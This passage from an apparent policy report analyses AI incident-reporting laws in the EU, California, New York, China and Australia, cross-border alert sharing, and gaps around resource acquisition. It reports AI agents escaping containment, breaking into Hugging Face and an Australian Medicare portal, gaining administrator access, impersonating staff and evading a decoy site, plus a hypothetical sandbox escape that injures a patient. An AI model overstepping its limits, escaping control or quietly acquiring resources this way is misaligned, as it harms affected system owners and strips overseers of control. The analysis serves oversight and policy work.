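*Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) reported that the government set up a taskforce to investigate the breach and consider whether anyone had committed an offence. The government also ordered a "rapid review" by the prime minister's department, working with the Signals Directorate, the AI Safety Institute, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Services Australia. The reviewers had to consider who should report AI-related cyber incidents, at what threshold and through which channel, as well as escalation inside government, which accounted for the last nine days.

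Services Australia was therefore helping to review an incident that involved its own inbox. Marles said the finished report shows that Australia has "really good cybersecurity protections", but outsiders cannot check this against the tabled emails. Albanese suggested that the government withheld the report for national security reasons.

In a letter to Albanese on 12 October, a parliamentary committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). This went further than the review. An expert inside OpenAI might have seen its internal record in August and told the Australian government before the company finished investigating. The expert could not have shortened the previous 54 days, when OpenAI itself had not noticed the breach.

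### The reporting duty planned for 2027

On 10 November the government released the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. Albanese also announced a new AI safety regulator with the power to impose significant penalties. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

The breach added urgency to a plan that was already under discussion. *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws* (cmwlsn, 2026) said on 18 September that the government's proposed national AI standards could include a duty to report such incidents. The prime minister's office apparently learned of the breach about a day later.

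It is not yet certain how firm the duty will be. Recommendation 3 is only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". Albanese went further and said that the standards will require companies to notify the government rapidly of incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). Neither the recommendation nor his statement is binding, but until there is a bill, the statement is the better guide to the government's intentions.

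The reporting trigger could be much wider than in the American laws. Recommendation 3 would cover "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents" and does not mention injury or a minimum loss. A rule with that wording would cover the Medicare breach. It might also require reports of thousands of trivial cases in which a model did something odd during a test, so the drafters will need a threshold. A sensible threshold would be access to someone else's system without permission.

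The government has not said how many hours or days "rapidly" means, when the reporting period would begin or whether the new regulator would receive the reports. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, has asked where the government will find people qualified to investigate serious AI incidents. What happened to OpenAI's email suggests that having qualified investigators matters as much as the deadline.

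Recommendation 4 is to protect companies that disclose near misses, along the lines of Australia's "Limited Use" rules, which restrict what agencies may do with information companies give them about a cyber incident. Recommendation 8, by contrast, is for officials to consider criminal penalties for the worst regulatory breaches and a new offence of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by an AI model. Companies will therefore want to know exactly how far the protections extend before they volunteer any information.

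OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the parliamentary inquiry that the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents. He also said OpenAI had added monitoring that lets staff stop training if a model uses the internet in ways it should not. The government is considering a duty to maintain security controls throughout development. This could make such monitoring compulsory and reduce the delay that a reporting deadline cannot affect.

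The new rules would apply to frontier developers operating in Australia, according to Telecompaper's *Australia plans AI safety regulator and mandatory incident reporting*. They would presumably cover OpenAI but might not cover a developer with no Australian business, even though its agent could reach an Australian government website just as easily.

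## Where reports go after they are filed

None of the four reporting regimes requires the authority that receives an AI incident report to warn a rival developer or a government outside its territory. The EU and New York allow some sharing abroad, California's law lists only American recipients, and China's rules keep reports within the Chinese state. Companies and governments also have voluntary ways to warn one another, but they mostly use these to share research findings, test methods and press summaries.

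### Duty, permission and silence

A reporting law may require or merely permit the recipient of a report to share it. Many provisions do not mention sharing, which makes them harder to interpret. One official may conclude that sharing is allowed, while another, bound by confidentiality rules, may take the omission as a reason not to share.

| Law | First recipient | Who the recipient must tell | Who the recipient may tell | What the public sees | Foreign governments and rival developers |
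|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models (Article 55) | AI Office and, "as appropriate", national authorities | Nobody named | National authorities; some foreign regulators, in confidence | No individual reports | Permission for foreign regulators, silence on rivals |
| EU, high-risk systems (Article 73) | National authority, or the AI Office for systems it supervises | The Commission, or the provider's home authority if the AI Office received the report | Other EU authorities; some foreign regulators, in confidence | No individual reports | Permission for foreign regulators, silence on rivals |
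| California | Cal OES | Legislature and Governor, through an anonymised annual report | Legislature, Governor, federal government, state agencies | At most the annual report, from 2027 | Silence on both |
| New York | DIGIT office at DFS | Governor and legislative leaders, through an anonymised annual report | "Other governmental entities" | At most the annual report, from 2028 | Arguable permission for foreign governments, silence on rivals |
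| China (2025 Measures) | Usually the provincial cyberspace office | The national CAC, for the two highest severity levels | Nobody outside the Chinese state named | No individual reports | Silence on both |

Under the strongest sharing duties, reports move upward within one system of government. According to the European Commission, a national authority that receives an Article 73 report about a breach of fundamental rights must notify both the Commission and the national bodies that protect those rights. Article 73 ties notification of the Commission to the EU's general product-safety rules, which include a rapid alert system that circulates warnings among member states. A report about a faulty triage system in Poland could therefore reach Spain. Article 55 has no equivalent for general-purpose models.

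Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 78*, EU authorities may share confidential information outside the Union only when the exchange is necessary and complies with international and trade agreements. The recipient must be a regulator in a country that has already signed a confidentiality arrangement guaranteeing adequate protection. An official can therefore send a confidential report abroad on the day of an incident only if that arrangement is already in place. A general warning that reveals no secrets should be easier, because Article 78 leaves the authorities' powers to issue warnings intact.

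New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* lists expanded access to critical safety incident reports among the New York law's improvements on California's. Access does expand for officials, since "governmental entities" covers more bodies than California's list, but not for the public or other companies. When DIGIT decides whether to share a report, it may consider the need to coordinate with "other entities". A cloud company's need for a warning could therefore count in favour of sending a report to another government body, even though the company could not receive the report itself.

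### Following one report from Sacramento

Suppose a laboratory in San Francisco is testing an unreleased coding agent. On 1 December 2026 the agent leaves its sandbox, enters a San Diego hospital's network through an unknown flaw in a remote-access program, and disables an infusion pump, injuring a patient. The laboratory takes six hours to stop the agent. Hospitals in Lyon and Chengdu use the same program, and a rival laboratory in Seattle is testing a similar agent.

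This is a loss of control that causes bodily injury, so the laboratory must report it to Cal OES by 16 December. The laboratory files on the last day. In its "short and plain statement", it reports that an agent escaped from a test and injured a patient, but it does not name the remote-access program, because the law does not require it to. An official who wanted to warn other hospitals would not yet know which program to warn them about.

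SB 53 lists the bodies that may receive a report, and the EU's AI Office is not among them. Cal OES could send the report to the federal government, but it has no duty to do so. SB 53 does not cover what a federal agency does next, so the agency could inform the AI Office but SB 53 would not require it to.

The laboratory could report directly to the AI Office, but the AI Act may not cover this case under Article 2(8), because the agent was an unreleased model in a test. If the laboratory reported anyway, the AI Office could warn the French authorities, but Article 55 does not require the office to do so or give the hospital in Lyon a right to a warning.

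A forwarded report could also fail to match the recipient's categories. California counts a loss of control as an incident if it causes any bodily injury, while the EU requires serious harm to health. Schwab and colleagues note that California's "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident" have no direct counterparts in EU law. An official in Brussels would have to work out what the report meant under the AI Act before deciding what to do with it.

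**The same list of recipients does not include Chinese authorities.** Washington could pass on a warning through diplomats, but SB 53 does not specify when it should. The laboratory runs no network in China, so it does not have to report to the CAC. If an intruder later used the flaw against the hospital in Chengdu, the hospital might have to report the attack within hours, but that would be too late to protect it.

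**Being closer does not help the rival in Seattle.** Companies are not on SB 53's list either, and the rival cannot obtain the report through a public records request. Cal OES's anonymised annual report might mention the incident, but it probably won't explain how the agent escaped.

Ordinary software security practice would probably work better than any of these routes. The laboratory can tell the maker of the remote-access program about the flaw, and the maker can send a fix to customers everywhere, including those in Lyon and Chengdu. OpenAI notified a software maker in this way after the Hugging Face break-in. But the laboratory in Seattle needs to know how the agent left its sandbox, and it would not learn that from the fix.

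### The Frontier Model Forum

The rival might learn more through a private agreement. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body launched in July 2023, has six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All of them have signed a voluntary agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and capability advances unique to frontier AI, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

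The agreement dates from March 2025. In Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the organisation describes the three kinds of information it covers:

- vulnerabilities in models, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data;
- threats to models, such as people trying to gain unauthorised access to them;
- capabilities of concern, including hacking, help with weapons and model autonomy.

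Members may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards, testing models and preparing for incidents.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have used the agreement to exchange security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The group has also used it to develop guidance and test data on biological and cyber risks. The update does not say how many exchanges took place or name the faults that members fixed as a result, so outsiders cannot judge how much the agreement has achieved.

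An escape like the one in San Diego could count as information about model autonomy, so a member could share it. But the agreement is voluntary, and the Forum describes no deadline for telling other members about a particular incident, so the San Francisco laboratory could stay silent if it feared a lawsuit.

The Forum is also limited by its membership. All six members are American, and Hugging Face, Mistral, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not among them. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier companies and to explore sharing with governments. It could already help with resource acquisition, because its members Amazon, Google and Microsoft run very large cloud services. A warning about agents that rent servers with stolen passwords could reach their security teams, and the permitted uses of shared information include detecting unauthorised access.

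### Government institutes and the OECD

Government AI institutes also have a network, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its founding members included the United States, Britain, the EU and Japan, but not China. Members have run joint exercises to compare how they test models. These exercises help prepare them to interpret one another's findings, but they are not an alert service.

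The institutes do see incidents, because they test powerful models themselves. Schwab and colleagues report that in July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute published an account of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during its tests. The institute recorded 19 such events in ten evaluation runs. Other governments and rival laboratories could read the account because the institute chose to publish it, but the network does not automatically receive the reports that companies file with the AI Office or Cal OES.

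The OECD's incident monitor is open to everyone, but it relies on news coverage. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* consists of a short AI-generated summary and classification, with links to news articles. It classifies the break-in as a disruption of critical infrastructure. The break-in does not clearly meet the EU's definition, which requires the disruption to be serious and irreversible. According to a notice on the page, readers should not treat its contents as the OECD's official view.

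The monitor could not have warned Australia about the Medicare breach in August, for example, because no journalist had yet written about it.

The OECD's voluntary reporting framework addresses mismatched categories. If Cal OES and the AI Office both used it, an official in Brussels could compare a Californian report with European ones much more easily, but only if the official received the Californian report. A common form also wouldn't change the inconsistent legal definitions, which Sidhu and colleagues argue cause friction because they determine companies' obligations.

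### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is the closest thing to an international promise to share alerts. Participants agreed to it on 9 November 2026 at a meeting hosted by French President Emmanuel Macron. *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) refers to the urgency of "tangible and immediate results" in several areas, including incident reporting.

Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) says that policymakers, researchers and developers are "committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems". The signatories call rapid alert systems essential, but their commitment is weaker in the sentence that deals with alerts in detail. There they only "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They don't name a recipient or set a deadline.

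The Paris Call covers more kinds of events than the four reporting regimes do. It refers to serious cyber incidents, "AI control incidents" and "other material precursor signals of serious harm", which could include an agent that quietly collects passwords. It also envisages sharing among AI companies, among governments, and between the two. If the signatories built a system on those terms, the laboratory in Seattle and the authorities in France could both learn about the San Diego incident.

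Published lists of the signatories differ. Canada's announcement, as reported in Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026), named six countries and ten companies and said that others could still join. The Dutch government's list adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI, for a total of nine countries and nine companies. The extra countries may have signed later, but that would not explain why Sakana AI is missing.

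*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. OpenAI and Anthropic did sign, so both could start sending alerts to foreign governments without waiting for the US government.

The French safety group CeSIA criticised the declaration for lacking enforceable commitments. This is a fair description of the text, since a signatory that never shared an alert would be hard to accuse of breaking a promise. The declaration could still be useful if it leads to a common classification of incidents, which any alert system would need.

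### Talks between the United States and China

The US and Chinese governments have discussed AI directly, but they do not appear to have agreed on a channel for warning each other about incidents. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for their first formal talks on AI and issued no joint statement. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement did not cover runaway commercial agents.

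More recent talks have also covered commercial grievances. In November 2026, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* that Chinese officials had used talks in July to defend distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Officials arguing about whether one side is copying the other's models may find it hard to share details of how those models fail.

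Some researchers linked to each country want more contact. The World Internet Conference report on frontier AI had co-leads in Beijing and Cambridge, and contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Tencent. It calls for coordinated incident reporting and joint response, so that a finding on one platform or in one region helps protect others. The report does not represent the position of any government or company, and it leaves out military AI, where secrecy is strongest.

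### A single American channel

American reports currently go to state agencies, and the US Constitution bars states from making agreements with foreign powers without the consent of Congress. States do sign informal memoranda with other countries, but a formal confidentiality arrangement between Cal OES and the European Commission would raise legal questions. A federal regulator could sign one more easily.

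Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals before Congress that would each set up a frontier AI regulator in the Commerce Department: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. None was law as of 4 December. The SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might see an incident before the company decided whether to report it.

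Developers would not automatically report only to a federal regulator, because none of the three proposals would override stronger state laws. However, California and New York could let developers follow a suitable federal reporting standard instead of state rules. Only New York guarantees itself copies of those reports, so Cal OES could end up with less information than it gets now, even if the federal government gets more.

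Foreign governments would benefit only if Congress also addressed sharing the reports with them. If a federal office collected every American report but kept them confidential, the EU would have a better point of contact in the United States but would receive no more warnings.

The White House's AI Action Plan proposes an AI information-sharing centre, according to ML Strategies, a Washington consultancy. The centre would connect the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, with the Office of the National Cyber Director, and share threat intelligence across critical infrastructure sectors. This could help other American hospitals after the San Diego incident, but the hospital in Lyon would still depend on someone deciding to pass the warning abroad.

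### Models for compulsory notice

Two international agreements already require governments to warn one another about dangers that cross borders. The International Health Regulations, revised in 2005, cover disease outbreaks and other health emergencies. The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident covers releases of radioactive material.

| | International Health Regulations | Nuclear notification convention |
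|---|---|---|
| Who must give notice | Mainly the country where the event occurs | The country with jurisdiction or control over the facility or its operator |
| Trigger | An event that may be an international health emergency | An actual or likely release that could matter for radiation safety in another country |
| Deadline | 24 hours after national officials assess the event | Immediately |
| First recipient | World Health Organization (WHO) | Countries that may be affected, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and the IAEA itself |
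| What the international body must do | Send countries, in confidence, what they need in order to respond | Inform its members, parties to the convention and other countries that may be affected |

The nuclear convention has the better rule for deciding which government must act. An AI agent can run on servers in one country, belong to a company in another and do damage in a third. A rule based on jurisdiction over the operator would have made the United States responsible for warning Australia about OpenAI's agent, wherever the agent was running. Under the nuclear convention, warnings also go to the countries at risk, so they do not have to wait for a central body to decide that the danger is global.

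The health rules handle uncertainty better. A few diseases, including smallpox, always require notice. For other events, officials answer four questions: whether the impact is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread internationally, and whether it could lead to travel or trade restrictions. Two yes answers are enough to require notice.

A similar test for AI could replace the question about trade with one about whether an agent had entered a system abroad. The Medicare breach would then have required notice because it was unexpected and crossed a border, even though the data was not sensitive and nobody was hurt. The test would also give officials a reason to send a warning before they had confirmed any harm.

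Both agreements require contact points that governments can reach at any hour. OpenAI's warning to Australia, which sat unread for more than a day, shows why this matters. Governments could set up a list of national contacts for AI incidents at little cost, without first agreeing on a definition of loss of control.

Neither agreement includes fines for a government that fails to report, and a government cannot report an event it has not discovered. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the early international response to Covid-19, concluded in 2021 that the alert system was too slow. An AI treaty would face the same problems and would also depend on companies telling their own governments first.

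The history of both agreements suggests that governments may not agree on a treaty until after a disaster. After the Chernobyl explosion on 26 April 1986, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation before Moscow announced the accident. Governments adopted the notification convention five months later. The 2005 health rules followed the SARS outbreak of 2002 and 2003, during which China was slow to share information. Schwab and colleagues cite a Chatham House paper in which Wilkinson and others expect meaningful coordination on AI to become feasible only after a cross-border crisis, and only where existing institutions can support it.

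Even without a treaty, governments could write their reporting laws to require an authority that learns of an AI intrusion abroad to tell the affected country's contact point within 24 hours. National cybersecurity teams already exchange warnings across borders, and the Paris Call's signatories want alert systems to build on such arrangements. Schwab and colleagues found that most of the bodies governing AI in their 20 jurisdictions had mandates older than general-purpose AI, so using an existing channel would be normal. Cybersecurity teams are well suited to handling break-ins but less suited to handling an AI agent that opens bank accounts or persuades people to give it money.

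Such a clause would work only for incidents that companies must report. A separate rule requiring developers to notify the owner of any system their agent enters would avoid that problem. Data-breach laws in many countries already require companies to tell the people affected, and OpenAI gave similar notice voluntarily after the Hugging Face break-in.

### Objections to wider sharing

A warning can help attackers if it describes a flaw that nobody has fixed. The risk grows with every office that receives it, and some governments collect unpatched flaws for their own spies. In the San Diego case, sending the technical details to dozens of countries on the first day would be reckless. But the authorities could tell the software maker first and send other governments a short notice with temporary precautions, such as disconnecting the remote-access program. They can often describe the agent's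 behaviour safely without disclosing the flaw.

Companies also worry about trade secrets, which all the Western laws protect in some way. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticises the AI Act for failing to distinguish publication from confidential disclosure to a regulator, which binds a limited group of officials to secrecy. This distinction is a good reply to companies that resist reporting to their own regulator, but a weaker one across borders, because a foreign official may not be bound by the same rules and the company may have no practical way to enforce them. Confidentiality arrangements of the kind Article 78 requires can reduce that risk. Warnings also rarely need to include much secret information. The hospital in Lyon needs to know which program is vulnerable, not how the model that found the flaw was designed.

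Competition law poses a narrower problem. Rival laboratories that meet to discuss their models could end up discussing release dates or prices, or agreeing to hold back a product. The Frontier Model Forum handles this by limiting what members share and how they may use it, and its members have operated under those limits for more than a year. A regulator could remove most of the remaining risk by receiving the reports and sending each laboratory the same safety warning.

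Distrust between governments is much harder to overcome. A notice from Washington to Beijing could reveal what an American model can do and which American hospital is vulnerable. Schwab and colleagues also cite the analyst Anton Leicht, who argues that international instruments cannot bind a US government that considers control over domestic AI development strategically essential.

The United States and the Soviet Union both signed the nuclear convention during the Cold War, which shows that rivals can accept a limited duty to report. The convention makes notice of accidents involving nuclear weapons voluntary, which protected the secrets each side cared about most. An AI agreement could similarly exclude military systems and require only a few facts: when the incident happened, which foreign systems the agent entered, whether it had stopped and whom to call.

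The comparison is imperfect because other countries can measure radiation that crosses their borders. Moscow could not keep Chernobyl secret for long, whereas OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal without Australia noticing. A government that expects to be able to hide an AI incident has less reason to promise to notify others. But Hugging Face detected its own intruder and outside researchers found the German wiki, so a company or government that stays silent still runs a considerable risk of being found out.

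The Frontier Model Forum argues that companies will share less through voluntary channels if taking part can trigger a legal duty to report. It would therefore leave near misses and early warning signs mainly to those channels and keep compulsory reporting for precisely defined incidents. It also warns that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if a company must explain the root cause at once.

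The Forum's members are the companies that would bear these duties, so they have an interest in keeping them narrow. But their concern is consistent with Wei and Heim's evidence that companies share less when they fear punishment. Lawmakers can address much of it by adopting the short first notice that Wei and Heim recommend, and by barring regulators from using a shared warning as evidence against the company that sent it. They have less reason to keep reporting voluntary for every near miss, because the laboratory in Seattle might then get a warning as a Forum member, while a laboratory in Paris or Hangzhou testing a similar agent would get none.

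## Resource acquisition that no reporting law covers

An AI system, or someone using one, can gain a great deal of money, computing power or access without triggering a report in the EU, California, New York or China, mainly because reporting under the four laws mostly depends on what a victim has lost rather than what the AI system has gained. An agent that earns money honestly, or takes small amounts from many people, may never cause a loss large enough to require a report.

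Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, found that by the end of November 2026 no breakout by an AI agent had clearly met California's definition of a critical safety incident. New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition.

### Six kinds of resource

| Resource | Example of a gain | How the four laws treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | An agent sells a service or trades shares | They count only someone else's loss, above $1 billion in California and from RMB 5 million in China |
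| Computing power | An agent rents servers or takes them over | They count only the owner's loss |
| Data | An agent copies a company's private files | China counts large leaks of personal information and some thefts of important data; the EU may count a large breach of fundamental rights |
| Account access | An agent guesses a password | None counts access alone |
| Communication channels | Agents leave messages for one another on a public website | None counts it |
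| Authority over decisions | A company lets an agent approve payments | None counts it |

An agent can often use one of these resources to get another. For example, a password can give it access to a server, which can run more agents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had a message board and a set of exposed login credentials before they entered the company's systems. None of the four laws required a report when the agents acquired either one.

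Communication channels are easy to overlook because they cost their owners little. Hennis (2026) concludes in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* that the messages OpenAI's agents left on a German wiki fell below the AI Act's threshold.

Decision-making authority is the hardest resource for a reporting law to cover, because people usually give it to AI systems willingly and in small steps. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools by early 2026, and that many of these supported finance and business operations. Suppose a company lets an agent suggest payments in January, approve small ones in March and approve all of them by June. The agent then controls the company's spending without any reportable incident having occurred.

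### Seven situations under four laws

A duty to report an event can fail for want of any of five elements:

- **actor:** the law does not bind the person or body involved;
- **event:** what happened is not a kind of event the law lists;
- **harm:** too little damage resulted, or none;
- **knowledge:** the company with the duty does not know what happened;
- **territory:** the event took place outside the law's reach.

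The table shows which element fails in seven situations. In each, the model is large enough to meet the size thresholds in the American and European rules and is already on the EU market.

| Situation | EU AI Act | California | New York (from January 2027) | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent earns money and rents servers abroad through ordinary accounts | Harm | Harm | Harm | Harm and territory |
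| An agent uses an outsider's servers without permission and nobody is hurt | Harm, though the voluntary Code may call for a report | Harm | Harm | Territory, or harm; reportable if the servers are in China and the loss reaches RMB 5 million |
| An agent gains extra rights inside its developer's own systems | Harm | Event; reportable if the agent deceives its developer and materially raises catastrophic risk | Same as California | Harm |
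| An agent makes many small gains in several countries, each below every threshold | Harm | Harm | Harm | Harm, and usually territory |
| A developer lawfully uses AI to buy up chips, power contracts or company shares | Event | Event | Event | Event |
| Someone outside any covered company runs a downloadable model | Actor, and knowledge for the original developer | Actor and knowledge | Actor and knowledge | Territory, or harm; reportable if a network in China suffers enough damage |
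| A state or military does any of these | Actor, for purely military or national security systems | Event for lawful federal activity, otherwise usually actor | Actor | Territory, for operations abroad |

Gains through ordinary accounts, many small gains, lawful purchases, and use by a state or military normally fall outside all four laws. The other three situations are reportable only in certain circumstances. California's deception clause can cover an agent that gains rights inside its developer's systems. China's Measures can cover a break-in or a downloaded model if a Chinese network suffers serious damage.

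Unlike the Western laws, China's law binds whoever operates the damaged network. The victim would therefore have to report even if the AI developer stayed silent or nobody knew who the developer was.

### Ordinary accounts and lawful purchases

Suppose a laboratory tells an agent to run a small online shop from the laboratory's own servers. The agent spends the shop's profit on servers from a cloud company in Brazil, using the laboratory's ordinary business account, and starts more shops. The customers receive their goods, and the cloud company is paid.

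The agent was supposed to run only one shop, and the laboratory has lost control of it, but nobody has suffered a loss. If the agent had made its money by cheating customers, its conduct would count as "theft by false pretense" under California's definition of catastrophic risk, but the definition covers only a single incident that causes more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in losses.

Moving to another country rarely creates a new duty to report either. Schwab and colleagues looked for rules on reporting serious AI incidents in 20 jurisdictions other than the United States and China. Of the 105 entries they recorded, 27 were provisions that required or recommended some form of reporting, and 78 were confirmed absences of such provisions.

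When a developer lawfully uses AI to buy chips or electricity, the AI is doing what its owner wants. Suppose a laboratory's model finds undervalued power stations and negotiates ten-year contracts for their output. The laboratory may end up with far more computing power than its rivals, and competitors or governments may have good reasons to worry. But nothing has gone wrong with the model, and an incident reporting law is a poor tool for limiting a company's size.

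New York's law comes closest to covering this kind of resource acquisition. It requires large frontier developers to list their major owners but not their assets, so a filing would not show how many power stations a developer controls.

### Unauthorised use that hurts nobody

Break-ins without injury were the most common kind of publicly known incident in 2026. In September, Google said that a Gemini model had got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). The model had found information online and guessed login credentials that it treated as part of the test. Fischer and Presta write that an outside laboratory ran the test and Google told the public almost two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

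On those facts, the intrusions injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so neither California's law nor New York's would cover them. The EU's Code of Practice gives its signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but Fischer and Presta note that the European Commission's guidance on this point is not binding.

Some unauthorised acts do not involve a break-in. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic was testing on a practice copy of an American government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. The department processed none of them and said the model had not compromised its systems. Anthropic reported the episode to the government.

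The visa form, like the German wiki, was open to the public. In both cases the agents did something any visitor could do but nobody had authorised them to do, so a law that covered only break-ins would miss both.

### Extra rights inside the developer's systems

California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to the company's own systems, where outsiders cannot see what happens.

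Of the four laws, only California's deception clause was written with this situation in mind, and it does not cover an agent that gains its rights openly, even though such an agent has the same power as one that hid what it was doing.

The EU's rules address this danger mainly through prevention. Under Recital 115 of the EU AI Act, developers of the most capable models should protect them against theft, accidental leaks and circumvention of safety measures. A developer could fail to protect a model in these ways without causing any of the four harms that would require a report.

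### Many small gains

Suppose an agent takes €2,000 of cloud credit from each of 300 companies in 12 countries. It has gained €600,000 worth of computing power. Each victim has a minor billing problem, which it will probably blame on a mistake or an ordinary thief.

None of the four laws clearly requires anyone to add these losses together. In Europe, a €2,000 loss is unlikely to count as serious harm to a company's property. In California, even the total is far too small, and the damage must arise from a "single incident". The Chinese victims would have to lose RMB 5 million in one incident.

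The developer may not know either. Sidhu and colleagues leave open how to count an incident when one model's harm is spread across many people or separate deployments. If the 300 thefts came from 50 copies of a model that different customers were running, there might be nobody with enough information to recognize them as a single event.

### Downloadable models and companies outside the laws

Anyone can run a model whose weights are public, and its developer usually cannot see how they use it. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm, a program that copies itself from device to device. Matias and Zhang consider this more worrying than the Hugging Face break-in. A worm gains computing power and access with each device it infects, and a criminal who released one would not report it.

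The original developer would have a duty to report only if it learned of a qualifying incident and the altered copy still counted as its model. Governor Hochul said in her memo on signing New York's law that a developer's report on a model modified by an outsider may describe the limits of what the developer knows, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

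Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice must give users, other companies and third parties clear ways to report incidents to them, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). This could help developers learn about incidents when a victim knows which model was involved, but most victims will not know this.

Respectable companies can also fall outside the laws. In October 2026 Trajectory Labs, a firm that tests AI models, gave several agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. According to *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026), the agents searched the live website of the research group Epoch AI for answers that did not exist. They tried to break into its database and impersonated Epoch staff. Trajectory redirected them to a copy of the site, but they realized it was a copy and returned to the real one twice.

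Nobody was harmed, and both organisations published accounts of what happened. Trajectory was testing models rather than training one of its own above the legal threshold. Even if its agents had succeeded and injured someone, the American laws would have put any duty to report on the models' developers, who might not have known about it.

### States and armed forces

Each of the Western laws leaves out much of what governments do. The EU law excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. New York's law counts only nongovernmental bodies as developers.

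California's exclusion removes lawful federal activity only from the definition of catastrophic risk. If a laboratory's model escaped control during a military exercise and injured a soldier, the laboratory might still have to report the incident, unless its federal contract prohibited reporting. But if the same model collected passwords from foreign companies for an intelligence agency, the laboratory would not have to report it, because nobody would have been injured.

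China's Measures do cover government bodies, but a deliberate operation abroad would not normally damage the Chinese networks that the Measures protect.

This gap is hard to close because a government is unlikely to create a reporting duty that would expose its own intelligence operations, even though it can punish a company for hiding an incident.

### The stress test

Gomez and colleagues tested whether better-designed rules would catch the incidents that current ones miss. They wrote eight criteria, drawing on AI regulation and on older rules in areas such as public health, finance and nuclear safety:

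1. Was AI a cause of the incident?
2. Does an existing exclusion, such as the one for military uses, apply?
3. Did the AI help with a mass-casualty weapon, did someone take a model's weights, or did the developer lose control? Any of these triggers escalation, whether or not harm has followed.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, assess them together.
5. Has a recognised kind of harm occurred, and was it severe?
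6. Does containing it require international coordination?
7. Could permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

The team then applied these criteria to ten incidents to determine at what point each would have triggered a response, and on what evidence. They also varied individual facts to see whether the result changed.

| Result | Incidents |
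|---|---|
| Escalate: needs international coordination (5) | State-linked hackers using an AI coding tool; sexualised deepfakes; psychological harm to chatbot users; a Russian influence campaign; Russian-aligned propaganda planted in AI training data |
| Alert: other countries need information or support (2) | The exposed Moltbook database; a coding agent that publicly attacked a software volunteer |
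| Discard: no international response (3) | An alleged ricin plot in which AI's role was unconfirmed; reported military targeting systems; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

People used the chatbot Grok to make about 6,700 non-consensual deepfake images an hour at the peak. A single image might rate two or three on a five-point severity scale, so the team could escalate the case only by treating the images as one pattern.

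From these cases Gomez and colleagues identify four design patterns that lead existing laws to miss incidents. Each applies to resource acquisition:

- **Waiting for confirmed harm.** A developer may see an agent collect passwords but never learn what happened afterwards.
- **Judging each incident alone.** The 300 small thefts of cloud credit stay invisible.
- **Setting thresholds that do not work in practice.** The EU's wording on fundamental rights would require a developer to identify every relevant legal obligation and work out how to detect a breach of each one. California's figures are clear but so high that a breach harming 10,000 users could fall below them.
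- **Treating a lasting condition as a single event.** A gradual transfer of authority to an agent has no start date from which a deadline could run.

DLA Piper (2025) supports the criticism of the EU's thresholds. The law firm found that many terms in the definition of a serious incident are undefined or vague, and it reported broad criticism from industry.

The study misstates California's reporting duty. Citing section 1107, it states that a theft of weights must be reported if it causes death, bodily injury or property damage. That section is in the Labor Code and concerns whistleblowers. The reporting duty uses section 22757.11(d) of the Business and Professions Code, which covers such a theft only if it causes death or bodily injury. The mistake does not weaken the study's argument, because the enacted duty is narrower than the one the study criticises.

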